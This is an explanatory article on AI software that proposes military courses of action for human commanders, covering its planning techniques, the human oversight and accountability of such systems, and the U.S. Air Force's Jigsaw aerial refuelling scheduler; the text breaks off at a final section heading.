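# Human command with machine control: AI-generated options for military commanders, human oversight and accountability

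## What does it mean for a person to command and a machine to control?

In human command with machine control, a person decides what a military force will do and software works out how the force could do it. The software returns one or more complete plans, which the person accepts, changes or rejects. In most armed forces, a staff of officers does this planning. Advocates expect software to do it faster and to find plans that a staff would miss.

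In *Mosaic Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) use the term "human command and machine control" for the way a commander and software work together in a wargame they ran at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a policy research institute in Washington. The game is set in about 2035, and an enemy has placed long-range radars, air defences and missile launchers in Tanzania and Kenya. An American commander types an order that states the tasks, their location, timing and priority, and the risk the commander will tolerate. The software returns three plans, each of which covers every task and names the units that would carry it out. The commander then picks the plan that determines the next few hours of the war.

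### Command, control and the plan between them

Soldiers usually treat "command and control" as a single term, but "human command with machine control" separates the two. Command is the authority and responsibility to decide what a force will do and to accept the risks. Under the U.S. Army's manual on the subject, *ADP 6-0* (2019), command belongs to an individual, never to a headquarters. Commanders can delegate authority to subordinates but not responsibility, and they answer for whatever happens, or fails to happen, under them.

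Control means assigning units, routes, timing and resources so that the force carries out the decision. A U.S. Army manual describes command as more art than science and control as more science than art, because control deals with things a staff can measure, such as the physical limits of its own forces and the enemy's. That makes control the obvious part to give to a computer, but the two are not fully separate. The manual also treats control as inherent in command, leaves the commander to judge how tight the control should be, and warns that machines and calculations cannot precisely control a war.

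The machine generates courses of action, or COAs, for the commander. Each is a complete proposed way of doing a task, including which units take part, what they do, when and by what route. If the task is to take a bridge, one course of action might send infantry across the river upstream at night, and another might land troops by helicopter on the far bank. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists five tests. A course of action must be feasible with the time, space and resources at hand, suitable to the task and its purpose, complete, and acceptable, meaning its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It must also differ from the others, since near-copies don't give the commander a real choice. Software can calculate much of feasibility, but acceptability is harder to calculate because the Pentagon's definition, reprinted in *Military Dictionary*, includes proportionality,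 the law of war and political support.

Every course of action has to serve the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. Commanders write it themselves, and the U.S. Army wants it brief enough for soldiers two levels below them to remember. It is meant to let people act sensibly when the plan fails. An Army manual gives the example of an April 1864 letter in which Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston and push into the enemy's interior. Grant declined "to lay down for you a plan of campaign" and asked Sherman to send him one. Sherman did, and explained in his own words that its purpose was to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies.

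That exchange has nearly the same structure as the one in the wargame. A superior states the work, receives a plan, and can approve it. But Sherman understood what the work was for. Software that receives a list of tasks may produce a plan that completes all of them but fails to achieve their purpose, so somebody has to compare the plan with the intent.

Since Grant's day, staffs have taken over much of the labour. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* traces how general staffs grew more complex between the two world wars, as distances and speeds increased and more information came in. American staffs now follow a set sequence, which Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* outlines from Army doctrine. They analyse the mission, develop several courses of action, analyse and compare them, help the commander select one, and write the order. Each staff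 officer also follows one field and works out how news from it affects the plans, as the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* explains. Machine control takes over the middle steps of this sequence. A person still selects the course of action, which Army doctrine treats as part of command.

### Where the phrase comes from

The case for giving that middle part to software began with a proposal about what forces should consist of. In August 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced an idea called Mosaic Warfare. Satellites, stealth aircraft and precision weapons had given American forces their advantage. But according to DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (2017), other countries could by then obtain comparable technology, and new American systems took so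 long to develop that some risked being obsolete on delivery. DARPA wanted many cheap, simple units that a network could combine as a task required, like tiles in a mosaic. If an enemy destroyed some units, the rest could still work together. In another DARPA article, Tom Burns, who directed the office behind the idea, argued that large numbers of expendable craft could fight in the open, where conventional wisdom held that American forces would die.

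Such a force is hard to plan for. A destroyer carries its own sensors, command centre and weapons, but with simpler units the planner must first assemble a working combination of these. *DARPA's Mosaic Warfare*, DSIAC's repost of a 2019 press account, compares the commander to a child building a LEGO spaceship from loose pieces, without a kit or a blueprint. The planner also has many combinations to consider, since ten sensors, four command posts and ten weapons that all work together can form 400 different chains from detection to attack (10 × 4 × 10), not counting choices of time and route.

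Dan Patt was deputy director of that DARPA office in 2017 and later co-wrote the DARPA-sponsored CSBA study with two others. The study is advocacy by people close to the idea, although they admit its benefits were still "largely theoretical" when they wrote. They would replace a group of three destroyers with a frigate and several uncrewed vessels, and part of their case is their doubt that commanders and staffs could manage so many units without automated help.

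Clark and colleagues also expected software to search more widely than officers do. It could go through every combination of units and tactics and find plans that no doctrine contains. Some of these, they argued, might have a lower estimated chance of success than a familiar tactic but still work better in practice, because the enemy would not expect them. This makes the commander's choice difficult, because the familiar plan has the better estimate, but the estimates may not account for surprise, which is the reason to choose the unfamiliar plan.

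Speed against a capable opponent also matters. Chinese and Russian sensors and long-range missiles threaten large American formations, so the CSBA study by Clark and colleagues proposed confronting enemy commanders with more simultaneous problems than they could sort out in time. They also expected jamming to cut many American commanders off from headquarters. Existing doctrine addresses this with "mission command", under which a superior states the intent and the subordinate on the spot decides how to achieve it. Clark and colleagues objected that a junior commander in that position has no planning staff and may decide badly or fall back on habits that an enemy can predict, so they proposed using software to do the staff's work.

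In a follow-up study, *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Walton called the aim an "optionality advantage", which means keeping many courses of action open for one's own side while closing off the enemy's. They contrasted this with the usual practice of picking the plan most likely to succeed and promptly committing forces to it, which leaves fewer choices later.

### The loop, step by step

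The CSBA study describes a cycle that starts and ends with people. The commander first forms an overall approach to the operation, in line with their superiors' intent. The tasks come from this approach, and the commander enters them through a computer interface as a task order, along with an estimate of the opposing force's size and effectiveness.

The control system, the software that turns the task order into proposed courses of action, then identifies which units are in communication. It leaves out any unit cut off by jamming and keeps the group small enough for one person to manage. The commander chooses which units in this group the software may use.

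Next the software queries those units for data that help show whether they can assist, such as their distance from the operation, relevant capabilities and physical characteristics. In the wargames, an auction-like process then matched units to tasks. The software models and simulates possible ways of doing the work and proposes one or more courses of action, each with a group of units, tactics and movements for every task. Clark and colleagues liken this to Uber, which assigns a ride to the driver with a suitable car who can reach the passenger soonest. The comparison fits the matching of units to tasks, but it leaves out an enemy trying to destroy those units.

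The commander and staff then check the proposals against the strategy and guidance from higher command, and their capacity to do this limits how many tasks one commander can run. The study called for the software to explain each proposal, for instance with a drawing of the manoeuvre, the chain from sensor to weapon and the communications that the plan depends on. It described this as essential because people cannot easily trace a machine-learning model's predictions back to its input data.

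A commander who finds the proposals inconsistent with the intent can change the task order and run the software again. In the wargames, this was the only remedy. Players who rejected a course of action could not write their own, because the designers feared a return to predictable habits. They could only change their orders, their estimate of the enemy, the priority of tasks or their preference for crewed over uncrewed units, and see what the software proposed next. This gave them much less power than a commander with a human staff has. Reruns also take time. While the commander deliberates, units can drift out of position, lose contact or fall to the enemy, though the study predicted a much shorter delay than in traditional planning.

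After the commander chooses, the staff sends orders to the units. Units that lose contact with one another use their own sensors and predictions to estimate what the others are doing. Units report when they finish, when conditions make the task impossible, or when something the commander asked to hear about appears, such as an unexpected enemy force.

### Informing, proposing and acting unless stopped

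Software can play three roles in a military decision, distinguished most simply by what happens if the person does nothing. Some software only informs. Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme, used AI to help interpret images, and an interpretation has no effect unless someone acts on it. Other software proposes actions, as in the CSBA loop, and nothing happens if the person ignores the proposal. Software in the third role acts unless someone stops it, so a distracted operator in effect approves the action.

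A decision support system is software that gives a person information or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. Clark, Patt and Walton use the term more narrowly. In their follow-up, they argue that most of what the Pentagon buys as command and control systems consists of operations centres and software for passing data around, and does not support decisions.

In Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*, a human is "in the loop" when the automation cannot act without that person's approval, and "on the loop" when it can act by itself but the person monitors it and can override it or switch it off. Short-range missile defence already has humans on the loop, because a person has no time to react. The CSBA loop has a human in the loop, at least at the outset. This guarantees that a person approves the action, but not that the approval is well considered. According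 to Breaking Defense, military leaders have to judge for themselves and not just click "okay" on the computer's battle plan, as people do with the terms and conditions on a phone.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval, whereas a system that proposes plans only produces a document or a display, which may concern fuel or transport as well as strikes. One operation can involve both. Clark and colleagues expected many units to operate autonomously once they had their tasks, so a commander who approves a course of action may be releasing machines that make later choices on their own. The Navy's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, one of the grey cases that Breaking Defense discusses, shows how this can happen. A person gives the missile a specific target, but near the end of its flight its computer has to find that target among decoys, jamming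 and other ships, some of them possibly civilian, so the person is arguably out of the loop for the last few minutes.

According to a 2026 analysis in Breaking Defense, enthusiasts and sceptics agree that people should control military AI but agree much less on how, and terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" are still ambiguous. Developments Today's *The debate is shifting from approval points to design architecture* reports that the analysis proposes bringing in human control much earlier, because a machine may have shaped people's understanding of the situation and narrowed their options before they are asked for approval. In the CSBA loop, the software is designed to narrow the options this way, discarding every other combination before the commander sees three plans.

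The CSBA study also expected the division of labour to change over time. Commanders would scrutinise the software's recommendations at first, then accept its plans more readily once it had a record of good performance. The software would start as decision support and later manage the execution of tasks, including sending the orders to units. The proposal did not extend to a system that decides which tasks need doing, writes its own task orders and approves its own plans, which the study gave as an example of general AI. In *Humanity’s Last Order*, Lacey (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence could push war beyond the speed of human thought, and that the commander's intent would then become decisive. Intent would also need a different form if David Petraeus, the retired American general, and his co-authors are right about autonomous systems. Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real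 autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* summarises their view that commanders will have to specify permitted and prohibited actions, geographic boundaries, time limits and conditions for aborting before the operation starts.

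## How does the software produce its options?

A control system has to cut an enormous number of possible combinations of units, routes and timings down to a few plans that a commander has time to read. Designers have four main ways to do this. They can have units bid for tasks, solve a mathematical optimisation problem, simulate candidate plans and score them, or have a language model write the plans. Some systems combine these, for instance by running a language model's drafts through a simulator.

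### Bidding for tasks

In their wargames, Clark and colleagues used an auction-like process as a simplified stand-in for a full control system. Each unit that the commander had released "bid" on tasks, and a bid was a rating of how well the unit could do the task within the limits in the task order. The software went through the tasks in order of priority, assigned units based on their bids, and returned a complete course of action.

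This procedure is quick and easy to follow. It typically fails because software working down a list can use up a unit that a later task badly needs. Suppose a commander has two units and two tasks, each unit can do only one task, and task A has priority. The chances of success are as follows.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unit 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Unit 1 makes the better bid for A and gets it, which leaves unit 2 for B. If the chances are independent, both tasks succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Assigning the units jointly puts unit 2 on A and unit 1 on B. This lowers the chance of success at A from 0.9 to 0.8 but raises the chance of completing both tasks to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

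The first assignment is better if A matters enough, though most people would pick the second. Suppose A is worth *v* times as much as B, and the commander wants the highest expected value. The first assignment then scores 0.9*v* + 0.3 and the second 0.8*v* + 0.8, so the first wins only if *v* is greater than 5. The plan that the priority rule produces therefore suits a commander who needs A above almost everything else, but not one who needs both tasks done. This means the assignment rule contains a judgement about what matters. Someone who sees only the finished plan may never learn of that judgement, or that the other assignment existed.

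### Solving for the best plan

Optimisation handles all the assignments together. A designer writes an objective function, the quantity the software tries to make as large or as small as possible, such as fuel burned. The designer then adds constraints, the conditions that any plan must meet. A program called a solver searches for the plan with the best objective value among those that meet the constraints.

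Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, built a model of this kind at the research organisation RAND. It covered the daily plan for American air attacks, which two shifts of planners produce largely by hand over 24 hours. The inputs were 50 partly planned missions, 20 aircraft of five types at eight bases, and four tankers. The solver chose which missions to fly and when, which aircraft to send, and where they would refuel, so as to maximise the total value of the missions flown. Every mission needed the right mix of aircraft, and every aircraft needed enough fuel to get home and time on the ground between flights.

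Walsh and colleagues compared the solver with a simple rule that schedules missions in order of importance, much like the priority rule in the example above. On 100 small problems of ten missions each, the solver always found the best possible plan, while the rule found it in 46 per cent of cases. The rule can assign many aircraft to one mission that is only slightly more important than several missions that need fewer. But on the full problem, the rule came within 17 per cent of the best possible value in two seconds. The solver took about ten minutes to overtake it, and after ten hours was within 2 per cent. They suggest running the rule first and letting the solver improve the resulting plan for as long as time allows.

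A plan is optimal only under the model's assumptions, and this is where the technique usually goes wrong. The RAND model assumed that every aircraft and tanker would be available all day, that any tanker could refuel any aircraft, and that refuelling took almost no time. Under those assumptions, the solver timed missions so that each tanker flight served an average of 7.5 missions, compared with 2.6 under the simple rule. That schedule has little slack, so a single broken tanker would presumably disrupt more missions.

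### Simulating plans and scoring them

A simulator needs candidate plans from another source, a starting situation, and a model of how the enemy behaves. It plays out each plan, usually many times because chance affects combat, and estimates results such as the probability of success and the expected losses. The software combines these estimates into a score and ranks the plans.

Detailed simulations are slow, and Clark and colleagues point out that a model that takes minutes to run can't help with a decision due in seconds. They proposed learned models, which estimate a plan's chances from data on past operations instead of calculating each engagement. These are faster but depend on having the right data. Deep neural networks, which need the most data, require many examples that closely resemble the case at hand. Few examples exist of jamming an enemy's air defence radars, and some of those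 may come from imitation or simulated radars. A learned model will still produce an estimate for a situation unlike anything in its data, and that estimate may look as precise as any other.

Simulations also tend to make plans look better than they are when the simulated enemy is weak. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, measured this with COA-Bench, a small test program that generates artificial scenarios and plans. They held one side's plans fixed in 50 scenarios. These plans won 92 per cent of the time when the enemy answered with a single randomly generated plan, but 82 per cent when the enemy could generate eight and use the highest-scoring one. The combat model is crude, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to real operations. Some drop is to be expected, though, since real enemies also look for the best reply.

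### Drafting plans with language models

A large language model works by continuing a text, so it can draft a military plan, which is mostly text. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the U.S. Army's research laboratory, was an early example. Goecks and Waytowich wrote a long set of instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo that gave it the role of a commander's assistant. The model had to give every friendly unit one of two commands, either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to engage a particular enemy unit. The only doctrine in the instructions was three short notes listing the forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones.

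The user then supplied the mission, the terrain, and a list of all units on both sides with their types and positions. The test scenario ran in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Friendly forces had to cross a river by bridge, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The terrain description gave the coordinates of four bridges. Within seconds the model returned a plan with a name, an overview and a command for each unit. The user could ask for changes in ordinary language, such as having both friendly aviation units attack the enemy's aviation units, and receive a revised plan.

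The overview had to explain why the plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. These criteria are close to the tests in military planning manuals, but the model wrote the explanation as part of the same text, without calculating any of it. The simulation that could have checked it ran only after the user had approved the plan. The units also kept to their opening commands throughout the battle. Goecks and Waytowich think this may be why the plans lost more friendly units than earlier AI methods that gave orders continuously.

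Later systems divide the work among several language-model "agents", each with its own instructions and role. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025), which applies the idea to exercises, argues that a single model answering a single prompt writes straight through, making a long document harder to keep consistent and to revise.

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Zhengzhou University in China, used agents to plan air attacks. One agent looks for routes that avoid the defences, and another estimates the expected success, losses and time for each route. A third writes a timed sequence of actions for the bombers and fighters. Ordinary rule-based software then checks the sequence's resources, timing and logic, and returns any errors to the planning agent for repair. This check can stop a plan that fires more missiles than the aircraft carry, but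 it can't detect problems that its rules don't cover. Plans that pass go to a simulator, which scores and ranks them.

That limit matters because language models mostly fail in planning by leaving things out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models fictional packets of ten to twelve planning documents and asked for a mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before it develops courses of action. It graded the results against 1,257 requirements written by experts. When a model failed to meet a requirement, it had left the point out entirely in 60 per cent of cases and made a wrong or unsupported statement in under 2 per cent. The models supplied 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those they had to infer. One packet named seven partner governments, but the model's brief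 referred only to "willing regional partners". An officer checking that brief for mistakes would find nothing wrong with the phrase, but the staff would still need the seven names to plan.

### Choices built into the plans

People make decisions at every stage of these techniques, usually long before the commander sees a plan. For example, they choose the weights in an objective function. COA-Bench scores a plan as 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk. Suppose two plans each have a cost of 0.3. The bold plan has effectiveness 0.9 and risk 0.8, and the cautious plan has effectiveness 0.6 and risk 0.2. The bold plan scores higher, 0.20 to 0.17. If a programmer swaps the weights for cost and risk, the cautious plan scores higher, 0.18 to 0.15.

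The scoring in COA-GPT's test scenario includes a judgment about which losses are acceptable. A plan gained ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and lost ten for each friendly unit lost, with further points for crossing or retreating over bridges. So losing six units to destroy seven scored better than losing none and destroying none. A commander who was short of troops, or who only needed to delay the enemy, would probably disagree with that ranking.

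Constraints can also hide choices from the commander, as can leaving a constraint out. Walsh and colleagues reran their model with a penalty for drawing one mission's aircraft from several bases, which they thought undesirable when communications are poor. The new plan had the same total mission value as the old one but used an average of 1.4 bases per mission instead of 1.9. Because the original model scored the two plans equally, only chance determined whether the commander received the one better suited to poor communications.

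A plan's simulated success can depend mainly on how the enemy behaves. In the wargames by Clark and colleagues, the commander at least chose the estimate of the opposing force. COA-GPT's simulated enemy moved to fixed positions at the river crossings and fired on whatever came into range. Huang and colleagues tested one set of plans, drafted by a general-purpose language model, against different simulated opponents in the easier version of their scenario. The plans succeeded 67 per cent of the time against an enemy controlled by another general-purpose model, GLM-5. They succeeded 4 per cent of the time against an opponent trained to predict the movements of the most important aircraft, so a display that gave only the first figure would make the plans look good.

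A setting the commander controls may have no effect on the plans the software generates. Vidra and colleagues found that their program stored the setting for how a scenario was framed but never used it when generating plans. They noticed because changing the setting left the results exactly the same. In a system in actual use, a commander who changed such a setting and got the same plans back might well conclude that the plans were robust.

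How to rank the options is a further choice, and people rely heavily on the ranking. In the wargames, the software gave each course of action a "figure of merit", a single number that combined its effectiveness against the enemy with how well it met the task order. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a true measure of the force's capability, yet the teams used it to choose among their three plans. A modest change to a ranking rule can alter which plan ranks first. When Vidra and colleagues selected enemy plans by a mix of quality and fit with doctrine, instead of quality alone, the selection changed in 56 per cent of scenarios.

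### Several options that are really one

Showing the commander three plans can protect against a bad ranking only if the plans differ. Software that lists the highest-scoring plans will often list near-copies. Suppose the best plan sends five of ten identical drones up a valley. There are 252 ways to pick the five, all with the same score, so the first plan that avoids the valley could rank 253rd, and a commander shown three options would not see it.

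A language model that is given the same request and documents repeatedly tends to return its usual answer in different words. COA-GPT's instructions required each course of action to differ significantly from the others, but this didn't guarantee that they would, and the request used in the experiments asked for one plan at a time.

If all three plans depend on the valley being undefended, all three will fail if it is defended. Comparing them draws attention to small differences in timing or fuel and away from that shared assumption. Software could apply the Marine Corps test that courses of action must differ from one another, if its designers defined how to measure the difference.

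Some designs try to produce varied options. Vidra and colleagues had five agents draft plans from different specialities, including intelligence, cyber operations and supply. Each plan's final score included credit for differing from the other candidates, with a weight of 0.10 against 0.45 for quality, so somebody again had to decide how much quality to give up for variety. Difference alone isn't enough either. In their main experiment, only about two of every eight candidates on average were "Pareto-optimal", meaning that no other candidate was at least as good on every measure and better on one. By those measures alone, a commander would have had no reason to choose any of the other six.

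Walsh and colleagues propose a trade-off between mission value and risk, which seems more useful to a commander. The solver finds the most valuable plan within a set limit on risk, raises the limit slightly and solves again. The commander then chooses a plan from the resulting curve by deciding how much risk the extra value is worth. That decision still depends on numbers for value and risk that somebody else assigned.

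### A whole planning system on paper

Most published systems cover only part of a staff's work. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a proposal by three South Korean researchers, describes how software might cover the whole planning phase. The design follows the stages of military doctrine so that officers can see how each stage leads to the next. The paper reports no tests.

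The system starts with mission analysis. A language model takes the order from higher headquarters and extracts the assigned tasks, the purpose, the constraints and the desired end state. It also infers unstated tasks, such as securing a road to reach an objective. The paper calls for the greatest precision at this stage, because errors here lead to flawed courses of action later. The models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested left out a lot at this same stage.

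Course of action development comes next. In the paper's example, a battalion must take a hill and a road, with about three enemy companies in the way. The software uses data on the terrain, the enemy's positions and the battalion's own units to produce several possible plans. Park and colleagues write that current AI can generate all the possible options from these data, which is hard to believe if taken literally. If ten units can each take one of five routes at one of six times, there are about 590 trillion combinations (30¹⁰).

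In the analysis stage, the software runs a simulated wargame of each of these plans against the enemy's most likely course of action. In the selection stage, it compares the plans by probability of success, expected damage and reliability, and recommends one to the commander, who makes the final decision. The software should also show the commander how it reached each prediction and at which point in the operation a plan gained or lost its advantage.

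Throughout, a separate four-step process supplies the picture of the enemy and the ground. The software first marks out the area and its main features, a task for which the authors think simple rules are enough. It then builds map layers for high ground, rivers, roads, obstacles and weather. Third, it combines reported sightings of the enemy with a template of how that enemy usually deploys, and a generative model estimates where unseen units are. The map shows sighted units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines. Finally, the software works out several things the enemy might do and picks the most likely.

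The options depend heavily on the guessed enemy positions, shown as dashed lines. These guesses are based on the enemy's doctrine, the enemy's predicted plan is based partly on the guesses, and the wargame tests friendly plans against that prediction. An enemy who departs from doctrine could therefore defeat every option at once. The paper includes a ranking of several enemy plans, so a cautious designer could test against the most dangerous plan as well as the most likely one.

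Nobody outside the armed forces can say how closely systems in service resemble this design. Park and colleagues worked from public doctrine because the details of military systems are secret, and they say this secrecy makes the current level of development hard to judge. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that accounts of secret systems involve educated guesswork. They also complain that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, a major supplier of military software, without scrutiny. Published research can show which techniques exist and how they fail in tests, but not the objective function of a classified system, the data and enemy model behind its scores, or how many plans it discards before a commander sees any.

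## What does the arrangement look like in aerial refuelling?

The U.S. Air Force has moved the scheduling of aerial refuelling to software in stages, and has published figures as it did so. Many military aircraft can't carry enough fuel for a whole mission, so they refuel from a tanker in flight. Planners decide which tanker meets which aircraft, where and when, and how much fuel it transfers. Planners at the American air operations centre in Qatar did this on a whiteboard until 2017. A program then began doing the arithmetic, and the Air Force later paid for a version that also proposes the matches.

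This software only writes a schedule. Pilots fly the tanker, and a boom operator steers the rigid tube that carries the fuel across. Two separate ideas would also automate parts of refuelling, but neither involves deciding who gets fuel. One is self-flying tankers, though Williams (2026) reports in *Air Force contemplates unmanned tankers* that the technology isn't yet available for aircraft that large. The other, which Peck (2026) describes in *US Air Force wants AI to assist aerial refueling*, would use AI to analyse footage from a tanker's cameras and give the crew feedback.

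### What the planners have to fit together

Planners call the aircraft that need fuel "receivers". Each request specifies a refuelling area, a time, a set of receivers and an amount of fuel. The tanker must be physically able to refuel those receivers, reach the area in time from its previous appointment, and arrive with enough fuel left.

Williamson (2018) explains in *Fueling the Fight*, a paper for the Air Force's staff college, that commands must approve refuelling between allies, and that politics can rule out a pairing even when the equipment fits. During NATO's 2011 air campaign over Libya, the combinations became so confusing that planners drew up a matrix of who could refuel whom. Tanker crews carried it in flight in case a controller sent them an aircraft they couldn't refuel.

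It is also not obvious what makes one schedule better than another. *The Dynamic Bowser Routing Problem* (2017), a study of a simpler refuelling problem, points out that scheduling a tanker fleet involves several ranked goals, not just minimising the distance flown. Williamson looked for ways to save fuel but deliberately did not change the placement of refuelling areas. Threats and the needs of the force dictate where those areas go, and the location that saves the most fuel may be a bad one militarily.

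### From the whiteboard to Jigsaw

The Combined Air Operations Center at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar planned tanker flights for the campaign against Islamic State on a seven-foot whiteboard. Each square on the board held one request. The team drew lines from tankers to requests and worked out transit times, compatibility and remaining fuel by hand. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Forward Deployed* (2018), Colonel Mike Drowley recalls that a change two hours into the job could force the planners to wipe the board and start again. Everyone concerned had to go to the board to see the plan, because it was not available anywhere else.

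According to Williamson, the board shocked Eric Schmidt of Google when he visited. The Pentagon's office for working with Silicon Valley, then known as DIUx, helped build a replacement called Jigsaw, which planners began using in spring 2017.

Jigsaw put the board on a touchscreen. When a planner dragged an icon to a new place, the program recalculated how much fuel the tanker had left and which airspace was free. It also reported scheduling errors. Planners could now redo a plan in minutes, but at this stage the software only gave them information, and they still matched tankers to receivers themselves.

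### How much did it save?

Published accounts agree that Jigsaw saved a lot of labour and fuel, but they differ on how much. The 2018 magazine report draws on officers at Al Udeid. *Cyber Airmen fuel innovation* (Shirk, about 2018), an Air Force article, quotes airmen who worked on the program. *The Air Force seeks to accelerate efficiency* (Poland, about 2021) gives later figures from the Air Force's energy office.

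| | Before Jigsaw | With Jigsaw | Fuel saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2018 | 5–6 people, 8 hours or more | 1–2 people, 2–3 hours | 400,000–500,000 lb a week |
| Shirk, about 2018 | 5 people, 8–12 hours | 3 people, 4–5 hours | $200,000 worth a day |
| Poland, about 2021 | 8–12 hours | 4 hours | 180,000 gallons a week |

According to Shirk, the work fell from between 40 and 60 hours a day to between 12 and 15, while the magazine reports a drop from at least 40 hours a day to six or fewer.

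At about 6.7 pounds a gallon, 180,000 gallons of jet fuel weighs about 1.2 million pounds, more than twice the 2018 estimate. Growing use may account for some of the difference. Federal News Network reported in about 2021 that the centre had come to use Jigsaw for every refuelling mission it ran, and put the saving at about 200,000 gallons a week.

The dollar figures are harder to believe. Officers valued the 2018 saving at $750,000 to $1 million a week, but Williamson's paper from the same year implies that fuel cost less than $3.25 a gallon. At that price, 500,000 pounds of fuel would cost under $250,000. The officers may have counted the cost of getting fuel into the air, which is far higher than the pump price. Kessel Run (2021), the Air Force software unit that took over Jigsaw, put total fuel savings at more than $500 million by May 2021. Shirk's $200,000 a day would come to about $300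 million by then, and the magazine's weekly figure to about $220 million at most.

Poland's figures for the schedule itself are at least consistent with one another. Jigsaw improved tanker use by 3.6 per cent, which removed 1.8 sorties, or flights, from the daily schedule and meant the Air Force needed nine fewer crews. That implies about 50 tanker sorties a day (1.8 ÷ 0.036). The program therefore cut the planners' work by more than half but reduced the number of flights by only about one in 28.

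### NATO's trial and purchase

None of those figures comes from a controlled comparison. The closest to one was an exercise on a NATO refuelling course in February 2020, in which four students scheduled 108 requests over an imaginary day. They took three hours and used 28 tanker sorties. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Tanker Planning* reports that one person using Jigsaw, with half an hour's training and no knowledge of refuelling planning, scheduled the same requests in an hour and a half with 25 sorties.

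That is one-eighth of the labour and 11 per cent fewer flights, but the test involved only one user and compared that person with students rather than experienced planners. The published result also does not cover how well either schedule would have coped with a broken tanker. The schedule with three fewer sorties probably had less spare capacity.

NATO bought Jigsaw in late 2020 and first used it in an exercise the following spring. In September 2021, units in Italy and Spain tested it and then adopted it as their main way of planning refuelling. Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Clow, who managed the purchase, told Kessel Run that the process now needed half the people for half the time. For him, "the ultimate datapoint" was a user who trusted the program enough to give up the old method. Such trust is good evidence that the tool is pleasant to use and fits how planners think, but much weaker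 evidence that its plans are good.

### Software that proposes the matches

In July 2019 the U.S. Air Force announced a coming update to Jigsaw called Pythagoras, which would enable "autonomous planning". The software would move from informing planners to proposing plans. Planners who drew the lines on the whiteboard knew why each tanker had each job, but with an auto-planner they have to work out whether a finished schedule is any good.

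The Air Force expected more from this step than Jigsaw had delivered. According to Poland, it estimated that planning would take under 30 minutes and scheduling efficiency would rise by a further 10 per cent, enough to carry out an average day's air missions with five fewer tankers. Roberto Guerrero, the official in charge of operational energy, told a conference that the gain might be 10 to 15 per cent and that fuel savings at Al Udeid could reach about a million gallons a week.

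A million gallons a week looks like the top of the range. If removing 1.8 sorties a day saves 180,000 gallons a week, removing five more would save another 500,000, or 680,000 in total. Getting near a million would take the full 15 per cent. Guerrero also gave the example of a 50-tanker schedule shrinking to 48, but that is a 4 per cent cut, about what Jigsaw had already achieved without auto-planning.

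It isn't clear how far Pythagoras got. The U.S. Air Force's *OE In Action*, from about 2022, describes the auto-planner's gains in the present tense, as though planners already had them, but also says the Air Force was still funding the tool's "development and fielding". The 10 per cent figure matches Poland's earlier forecast, so it probably isn't a measurement.

Refuelling planning has since become part of a larger suite called KRADOS, which also covers fighter and bomber movements and targeting options. Volpe (2021) reports that Al Udeid's centre was the first to use it in operations, in May 2021. DOT&E's *Air Operations Center*, the Pentagon test office's review for fiscal year 2024, found that nobody had yet run a dedicated operational test of the upgrades that include KRADOS, and that there were too few data to judge their effectiveness. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches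 Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center* reports that the Air Force is seeking AI "to accelerate decision-making" through a next-generation programme announced in February 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air force launches program to modernize Air Operations Centers* gives June 2027 as the target for a contract.

### Scheduling both sides at once

Jigsaw's planners took the receivers' requests as given and found tankers for them. Traditional planning tools also work in that order, scheduling the receivers' flights first and the tankers' second. A tanker that burns a lot of fuel may then have to fly a long way to meet a fighter, when a small change to the fighter's timing would have let a closer tanker refuel it.

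MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Aerial Refueling Optimization Engine* describes a program that schedules both together. It uses dynamic programming, which splits a large problem into smaller ones and reuses their solutions, to meet as many mission needs as possible while burning the least total fuel. In the best test scenario, it used 12.6 per cent less fuel than scheduling in two steps, and it helped most where routes and timings were complicated. This figure is not comparable with Jigsaw's 3.6 per cent, which measures tanker use against planning on a whiteboard. The laboratory says the engine is not yet operational.

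Marrone's *Advanced Aerial Refueling Optimization for the Mile High Fuel Club*, a student project at the laboratory, shows how much the order of the goals matters. Marrone ran an existing scheduler many times with the requests in random order, kept the schedules that used the fewest tankers, and combined their parts to burn the least fuel. Over 200 scenarios, this used 5 per cent fewer tankers and 0.7 per cent less fuel. Marrone also suggested that the Air Force could save about $3.6 billion if such schedules influenced how many tankers it buys. The fleet would then lack spare tankers, as the day's plan already does.

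### A plan with no tanker to spare

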